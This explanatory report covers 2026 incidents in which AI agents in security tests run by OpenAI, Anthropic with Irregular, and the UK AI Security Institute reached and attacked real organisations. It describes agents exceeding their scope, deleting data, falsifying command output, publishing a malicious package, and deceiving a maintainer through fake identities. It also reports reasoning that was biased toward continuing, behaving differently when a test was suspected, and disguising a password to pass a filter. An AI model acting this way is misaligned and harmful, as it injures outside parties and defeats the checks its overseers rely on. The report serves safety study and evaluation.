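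The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others persuaded agents with little of their allowance left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but help the rest learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused. The simple model of one agent comparing routes to its own objective explains why agents sought help, but not why they gave so much help to others.

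METR could read the agents' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research into the scorer would be useful to everyone and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Greenblatt adds that some were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for shared credentials and computers.

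OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run commands on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took the message as permission and went ahead.

Some agents declined to take part, and OpenAI quotes a few that read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. Others stayed but objected to particular tactics. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another told it not to. Some took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data.

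*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that presents METR's data for general readers, counts at least 20 transcripts in which an agent questioned whether to take part in the attack or other cheating. Three agents considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

The refusals kept some agents out of the attack and may have prevented particular acts, but they did not close any route, because later agents could still use the credentials on the board and the package service. Even if each of those 533 agents had independently refused 99% of the time, the chance that at least one would have gone ahead would still have been about 99.5%. A warning to OpenAI's staff would have been far more useful than a refusal, because staff could have stopped the whole test.

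### What the outside investigators could check

Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from July 7 to 13. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied roughly $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis and had the right to remove non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

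The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. METR's findings are good independent evidence of what the agents did and wrote in that week. The public depends mostly on OpenAI's account of its own failure for the warnings in May and June and the events of July 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt it gave the agents. Readers of that report therefore can't judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was out of bounds.

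Even the transcripts are imperfect evidence. METR found that in about 7% of them, agents had falsified the recorded output of some of their own commands. The cases it found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning concerned the automated scorer, not human readers, but METR could not rule out that it had missed others. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors finally see. These statements conflict if they refer to the same records, but they may refer to different ones.

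### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Many headlines said that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, but security experts disagreed about whether "rogue" was the right word. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejects it: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In his view, cheating was the way the agent found to do the task. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts "rogue" for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but doesn't use it to imply that the model had developed malicious goals. He also doubts that the agent merely did as it was told, because breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

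Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The same article suggested that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating.

All of these comments came before METR published the agents' reasoning in August. That reasoning counts against Fortune's suggestion, since the agents discussed at length how to make their cheating look legitimate. It also weakens Woodward's position, because many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but carried on. It doesn't support the idea of a hostile aim, since everything METR describes was tied to the test and to helping other agents with it. Hobbhahn's use of "rogue" fits the evidence best, though people who see the word in a headline will probably imagine something closer to rebellion.

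The word can also shift attention away from the people who ran the test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* objects that the dramatic framing "points at the wrong control", since people chose the goal, tools and permissions. It adds that a network rule can enforce a boundary that a prompt can only describe. Schneier on Security asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped its lab. One reader replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the conduct looked more like recklessness.

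Two researchers criticized how OpenAI contained the test. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, told Scientific American that running such a test was normal but that OpenAI should probably have cut the environment off from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School thought the test was neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. The August reports support Saxe's advice, since every route to Hugging Face depended on the agents first reaching the internet. They only partly support Casper's criticism of the monitoring. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' reasoning to these runs, but its network monitoring detected the agents on June 27, and the staff who saw the alert let the test continue.

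## Anthropic's tests with an outside partner: an internet connection nobody knew was open

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026 prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had ever got out of a security test. It began searching its records on July 23 and by the next day had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The internet connection was already open, so the models had not needed a zero-day to get online. Anthropic had believed they had no internet access and had told them so in the prompt.

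### How the connection stayed open

Irregular, a company that assesses AI models for security risks, built the test environments. In each one, the model received a fictional scenario and had to break into a machine and retrieve a flag. The runs that went wrong lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

Anthropic says the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between it and Irregular, and that neither company knew about it. Irregular allows controlled internet access in some tests because real attackers have it, so someone has to set the access correctly for each test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* lists clearer records of each test's setup among the remedies.

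The models got out of the test environment in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 had a direct internet connection from its test container. An internal research model got online through the machines it was supposed to attack, and Claude Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the exercise. A quick check from the model's own machine would have revealed the direct connection but could easily have missed the research model's indirect path, which was similar to the one through OpenAI's package service.

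The earliest known case dates from January 2026, six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Irregular points out that the logs of such tests are full of attacks the model is supposed to make, and that the models usually strayed late in a run, after hundreds of steps. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions either.

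### What the models reached

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them, or about one run in 23,500. Its follow-up in September raised the total to four incidents across seven runs. The first review had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious.

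| Model | Way onto the internet | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The same way out as the internal research model | Administrator access to a third party's system, further credentials and one person's personal information | The model used up its token allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A direct connection | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
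| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials in the exercise | 15 outside systems that installed its malicious package, and a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The machines it was supposed to attack | One company's application, from which it downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Opus 4.7 did the most damage. In the most aggressive of its four runs, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, which removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware.

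The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had almost the same name as the fictional target. Irregular says it normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one because the real domain was not widely known. It also describes all the public disclosures as one underlying issue from a single test scenario. That conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which each incident came from a different exercise and only one involved a shared name. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, the Surrey professor who objected to the word "rogue", says a shared root cause "is not the same thing as a single incident". Closing the internet connection would have protected all the companies, not just the one that a better choice of name would have spared.

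The incidents occurred in one run in 23,500, largely because few runs reached a real system. The models were less restrained once they had found one. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 run from points where the real company was within reach, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of the replays. In most of these it only read pages or data, but in about a fifth of all replays it went further.

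The models got there partly because the intended route had failed. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. The internal research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours, as configured. Opus 4.7 made about 1,800 unsuccessful moves against the right target before it looked elsewhere. These are real cases of the impossible or nearly impossible tasks in the worked example.

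The early Opus 4.6 also tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. In replays from a later point, when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. A way to quit is therefore a useful addition to a closed network, and it seems to work best if the agent has it before it starts looking for another route.

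### Why a false statement made real systems look simulated

A model that trusts the statement "you have no internet access" has to conclude that any website it can reach is part of the exercise. Practice networks are deliberately realistic, so a convincing website does little to change this conclusion.

The false statement can mislead even a model that reasons perfectly. Suppose the model is 99.9% confident that the statement is true, so the odds that a website is real are 1 to 999. A clue that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation raises those odds to 100 to 999, a probability of only about 9%. A model that started at even odds would be 99% sure after the same clue.

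But it can't do so indefinitely. A second independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 91%. Real clues are not fully independent, since a good replica of the internet would reproduce many of them at once. Still, the statement is a weaker excuse for a model's later actions, when it has seen more clues, than for its first mistake.

The statement probably also affected the people who set up the tests. None of the four prompts said which systems were in scope, and someone who believes a model cannot reach the internet has little reason to write rules for using it. Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase boundaries as instructions rather than as claims about the environment, which avoids the false inference but does not close the connection.

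Opus 4.7 drew a different conclusion from the open connection. It recognised that the company was real, but took being able to reach it from the exercise network as a sign that the company was taking part. When Anthropic interrupted replays to ask what the system was, the model said it most likely belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers. An agent that assumes its environment was designed with care can mistake an accidental opening for permission. Closing the connection would have removed both the opportunity and this reason to think it was allowed.

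### How three models responded to signs that their targets were real

In July, Anthropic compared the three models it then knew about. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 noticed that it seemed to be on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The internal research model, the newest, realised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

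The September experiments complicate all three descriptions. Anthropic replayed the runs from chosen points, sometimes after editing what the model had seen, and also interrupted them to ask the model questions.

Opus 4.7 mostly overlooked whether it had permission. It answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when asked whether it had authority to access the system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted this authority, it always acknowledged that it had none. Adding a record showing that the company was a long-established business barely changed how often the model acted against the site. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

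Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed a date in 2026, and never seriously reconsidered. When security scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors. While trying to open the accounts it needed, it also searched for cryptocurrency, which is an unlikely part of a security exercise.

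To measure how far the model had misread the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies lacked the earlier context assuring them that there was no internet access, and Anthropic asked them directly whether each result looked real.

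A different experiment provides better evidence on whether Mythos 5 attacked because it mistakenly believed the internet was simulated. Anthropic returned to the point where the model committed itself to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. If the mistaken belief had been driving the attack, weakening it should have reduced the attacks. The model stopped publishing by its original route only when it was told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

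The internal research model tested more seriously whether the internet was real. It used about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the question and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Much later it recognised a real company's name and stopped, which was the most encouraging event in Anthropic's July report.

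That decision to stop may have been lucky. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Suppose each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping. The probability that it would still be going after 100 actions is

0.945¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

If its decisions were closely linked, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might have continued for as long as the test allowed.

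Newer models do not reliably behave better. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, and had an automated tester try to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The absolute figures depend heavily on the tester's methods, but the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 is too large to be consistent with steady improvement.

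### Other companies' models

Irregular ran similar tests for Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that its models, which had also been told they had no internet access, had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May and stopped after determining that they were real. According to Willison (2026), Google had known about the incidents since July but confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

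Meta confirmed in early August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The model also changed the company's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Irregular called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed, Cyber Daily reports. Frontier Security, a security firm, reported a separate case that did not involve Irregular, in which the model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the model found its way online during a test and downloaded the answers, but did not hack anyone. Frontier told reporters that it had not meant to enable internet access. AISI, which publishes the Inspect testing software, rejected Frontier's account and said that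 users are responsible for configuring the software, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). The models were told to attack something, but they had a false description of their surroundings and no list of permitted targets. They used a connection that was already open instead of breaking out, and none of them pursued a goal of its own. The cases at other companies strengthen this reading, because models from four developers with different training methods went wrong in the same partner's tests. Google also does not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment.

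Irregular goes further, arguing that the incident with the shared name shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could break into it. The poor protection makes the attack weak evidence of skill, but Opus 4.7's choice to attack a site it knew to be real is a separate matter.

By August 31, Anthropic had changed its position. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In the September assessment, it kept both alignment problems, calling them "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", but withdrew the July claim that the models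 attacked because they believed their targets were simulated. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

The main evidence for an alignment failure is that Mythos 5 went ahead just as often when the signs of a real target became stronger. Further evidence comes from its answers to questions, which acknowledged possible harm to real systems up to 88% of the time soon after it committed to the plan but only about 15% of the time later in the run, although it had no good evidence that the danger had passed. Anthropic also found hints of unspoken doubts in the model's internal activity, but considers them inconclusive. The case is weaker for Opus 4.7, which mostly stopped when it saw that it lacked permission, and for the early Opus 4.6, which had tried to quit.

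These experiments are limited because Anthropic ran them on its own models and relied heavily on other models to grade the results, and because a replay that begins late in a run carries over whatever the model has already done. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

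The two readings are compatible because the open connection explains how the models could harm real organisations at all, while the models' dispositions explain why they used the connection as they did. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments, but those dispositions matter wherever an agent needs internet access for its work. "Operational failure" accurately describes what went wrong in the tests, but the term is misleading if people take it to mean that the models behaved acceptably.

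Anthropic thinks a choice it made during training probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour. It trained one version of the model partly on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained a second version without these tasks. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it as the final model. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake.

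## The UK AI Security Institute's tests: internet access granted on purpose

AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately, whereas Anthropic's test models were online by accident. AISI wanted its agents to have the same access as a human attacker and to be able to download tools for their task. Open internet access was standard in its cyber tests at the time. In late July 2026, some agents used the connection to target real people.

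The sandbox protected AISI from the agents, but people on the internet had no protection from them. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems, and AISI says that no agent tried to break out or attack those systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) mentions several runs in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of the evaluation computer, which is consistent with AISI's statement only if that computer was part of the exercise.

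### Ten runs out of 122

AISI was comparing an established cyber range, a simulated network on which agents practise attacks, with a new one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs. AISI counted 19 actions, across 10 of these runs, in which an agent went beyond the scope of the test on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
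| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five. The five other models stayed in bounds, but they had only about nine runs each, which is weak evidence that they always would. A model that went out of bounds in one run out of ten would still have a 39% chance of nine clean runs (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). The 19 actions weren't independent, since most came from one agent's sustained effort.

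Overall, agents acted out of bounds in about one run in 12, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review of its own tests. Most of the gap is probably because every AISI agent could reach real systems from the start, while few of Anthropic's runs reached one.

### The attempt on a real software project

In the most serious run, the agent had to break into a small practice network. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's analysis, the agent first tried methods within the rules, which failed. It then found that a machine in the exercise was contacting GitHub, a website where developers share code, and concluded that the machine would download malware placed in the right project there. It chose a project belonging to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

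The agent proposed a malicious change and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer (one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts) to approve it. An outside developer examined code the agent had uploaded and warned the maintainers. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent then called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious code again in what looked like a correction. The maintainers never accepted the change, and the agent was still pressing them when it used up its token allowance.

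Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen a model put this kind of pressure on real people in any earlier incident or internal test. It rated the case about as serious as the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The AISI agent strayed somewhat less from its task, because it tried the permitted methods first, but it was more dishonest.

Agents also sent messages and files directly to people, and planted instructions where they expected other AI systems to follow them. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, but all of them could read and write on the same public website. OpenAI's package service had linked its sandboxes in the same way. Isolating each machine better would not have removed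 this link, because every agent was allowed to use it.

### Five causes, of different weight

AISI names five causes. The agents kept looking for a way through after the obvious ones had failed. Some task prompts contained errors. Internet access was open. Nobody had built monitoring for this kind of evaluation. The prompts did not forbid agents to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people, because AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

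The errors in the prompts put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so an agent that obeyed its instructions could see no way to complete an already hard task. This happened in the most serious run, and Anthropic thinks it made success within the rules "very difficult, if not impossible". In the worked example, an agent in this position has the most to gain from any other route. But the errors don't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI found that agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

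The same faulty prompts provide some evidence about whether the missing prohibition would have worked. They mistakenly put a network off limits, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in 7 of the 10 runs in which it received such a prompt. This is a severe test of an instruction, because obeying it meant failing the task, but it is also when designers most need agents to follow instructions. Telling the agents to leave outsiders alone might well have prevented some of the 19 actions, but these seven runs make it hard to believe that it would have prevented them all.

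AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of July 28, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken much longer to stop or discover their own incidents. Even so, agents had been acting against outsiders since July 25. Monitoring the runs live could have caught this earlier, though only after an agent had started. By early August, AISI had also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar cases it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

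Of the five causes, open internet access is the only one whose removal would have protected the maintainers in every run. A less persistent agent, a correct prompt, a clear prohibition and a live monitor would each have made harm to them less likely.

### Why a human reviewer was a narrow margin

AISI investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm, and it credits people outside the institute for this. A maintainer refused the malicious change, and a member of the public was suspicious enough to open the code only in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

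A human reviewer is a safeguard outside the model but does not fully satisfy the design principle, because the agent could still try to influence the reviewer. Most of its deception was meant to change that one person's mind, and it continued for as long as the agent's allowance lasted. A second email from a supposed colleague does not make a network rule more likely to allow a blocked connection. The maintainers had also never agreed to be part of AISI's containment and did not know that a test was under way. AISI afterwards paused its highest-risk tests and tightened its network controls before resuming most of its work.

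Anthropic says the safeguards it runs on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. According to iTnews, Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 itself without the classifiers built into Fable 5, and offers it only to invited organisations for defensive security work.

### What the agent did when the target was plainly real

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by restarting the run with different information (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

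The researchers used compaction: when a task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. They made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change. They replaced the wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added as many as 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns. Another model made up the results of its commands, so nothing Mythos 5 did could reach anyone.

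The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. They counted Mythos 5 as continuing the attack if it completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action. It continued in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as low as about 86%, but the clarifications did not have the effect that the "mistaken identity" explanation predicts.

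The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 directly at the same point in the run. After about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. So the model could draw the right conclusion from the information, but it continued the attack anyway.

A direct order had much more effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays (12%, though with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%). Järviniemi and colleagues point out that operators usually put such limits in the prompt, not in a summary of earlier work, and a model may give the prompt more weight. But the researchers also had the advantage of knowing whom the agent had chosen to attack. Someone writing a prompt beforehand can't name a third party the agent hasn't found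 yet, and has to rely on a general rule.

Anthropic had found a similar contrast when it replayed its own incidents. Evidence that a company was real did little to change Opus 4.7's behavior, but a firm note from the operator stopped it. This gives designers a reason to write explicit limits instead of trusting an agent to infer them from the facts, and to expect some agents to cross those limits anyway.

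### Bad arguments for a convenient conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 used "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended partly on whether they would let it get on with the task. They collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because there was a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such assistants. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, that no other route seemed open, and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes the attack was the intended route.

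Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. But their one-sidedness is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because the maintainer was real and a model could reach that conclusion with good arguments. Testing Mythos 5 with a simulated target would show whether it also gives invalid arguments for the more cautious conclusion that the target is real.

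Another experiment avoids much of this problem. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. The longer the attack continued, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 assess what the agent had learned in the meantime. In 18 of the 25 replays, the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, and it supported a link in only one. Mythos 5's answers had therefore moved in the opposite direction to the evidence. Opus 5 may have misjudged some replays, but grading error alone is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

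Because an agent's answers can differ from its actions, a designer might question it before each risky step. These results suggest asking a fresh copy of the model that has not spent hours on the attack. Something outside the model would also have to block the step if the answer was unfavourable, since giving the right answer did not stop the agent in these replays.

### Before and after the attack begins

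Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on October 23, the same day as AISI's paper. Anthropic also replayed the run without real internet access, but it started from several points in the run, and the results depended heavily on the starting point. The figures are in Bot Mutiny.

In replays that started before the first step of the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. In replays that started midway through the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped on its own 2% of the time, and 5% of the time when the transcript made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic tentatively attributes the smaller effect later in the attack to a kind of "momentum".

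This helps reconcile the two studies. AISI's researchers restarted the run from a point after the agent had acted against the maintainer, so their clarifications came too late, like Anthropic's later edits. If they had restarted it from an earlier point, the agent might have been much easier to dissuade.

The fall from 83% to 13% is the most favourable evidence for relying on a model's judgement, but the situation was artificial because Anthropic wrote the thought about harm into the model's reasoning. The experiment shows what Mythos 5 does once it has considered the harm at the right moment, and a designer has no dependable way to make it do so. Considering the harm isn't always enough, either. In AISI's replays, the models' reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

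Both studies rely on simulated tool results and use language models to classify what happened. Anthropic also notes that the other models it tested had to continue from work Mythos 5 had done. A model that would never have started an attack may behave differently when it finds a half-finished one in what looks like its own record.

### Newer models and the suspicion of being tested

AISI's replays included other recent models. Six of the seven in its main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question they were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

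Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges to find out how often models start such attacks themselves. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it and named the permitted target. The researchers then recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of a public software project.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
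|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

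The reasons in the last column matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be impractical. A more skilled model with the same reasoning might go ahead. Opus 4.8's rate is probably too low, because most of its runs hit the text limit before they finished.

Newer models are not necessarily safer. In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while newer Anthropic models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so between 0% and 13% of the time. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported this rise in September, based on tests AISI ran before GPT-6 Astra's public release.

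According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to its newer models' improvement, but AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while Anthropic's later models did so much more often. The researchers interpret the replays as showing that this awareness generally led models not to attack.

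Suppose a model suspects an alignment test in 80% of test runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 30% of the rest. The test then records an attack rate of

0.2 × 30% = 6%.

If the same model faced equally tempting situations in real work, and suspected a test in only 1% of them, it would attack in

0.99 × 30% ≈ 30%.

Nobody knows how closely any real model resembles this one. A model could also have become both better aligned and better at spotting tests, in which case the low rate would be mostly genuine. Järviniemi and colleagues had no access to the training data and experiments that might distinguish between these explanations.

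The opposite error is possible when a model thinks nothing around it is real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% may therefore overstate what it would do to a real project, although the attacks were outside its instructions in either case. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said the same about the maintainer.

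A designer can't yet convert either figure into a probability that an agent will leave an open route alone. Opus 5.5's result is the best of the eight, but even if it had no idea it was being tested, 300 runs without an attack would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 1%. That is too high for a service that runs thousands of agents with open access to other people's systems.

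## The same behaviour in ordinary tasks

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all told their agents to attack something, so one could object that the agents' hacking, though sometimes aimed at the wrong targets, reveals little about an agent that fills in a spreadsheet. Newport makes this case in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*. The whole purpose of a system built for ExploitGym is to get round network restrictions and break into servers, so Newport sees nothing surprising in the attack on Hugging Face except OpenAI's carelessness. Newport adds that programmers who use similar tools at work supervise them closely because the tools' plans are often odd.

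Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, also blames the people who ran the test. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, he points out that they measured success by whether the model achieved an objective, relaxed some of the usual controls, and underestimated how well it would find an unexpected path.

Much of Buckley's description would fit an ordinary coding job, which also has an objective, a check on the result and paths that nobody foresaw. But the coding job does not include an instruction to attack. If that instruction causes the behaviour, the behaviour should disappear in tasks unrelated to security.

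### Irregular's simulated company

Irregular, which also built the environments for Anthropic's tests, published experiments on this question in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's disclosure. In Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, agents do three routine jobs on a fictional company's network.

| Job | What stood in the way | What agents did in some runs | Who made the request |
|---|---|---|---|
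| Look up information in the company wiki | An "access denied" message on a restricted page | Exploited a flaw to gain administrator access and read the page | An ordinary user |
| Download a file to a backup server | Antivirus software that blocked the file | Used an administrator password they found in a script to turn the antivirus off | An attacker |
| Write a social media post from a technical document | A filter that blocks posts containing passwords | Disguised the password so that the filter missed it | A malicious user |

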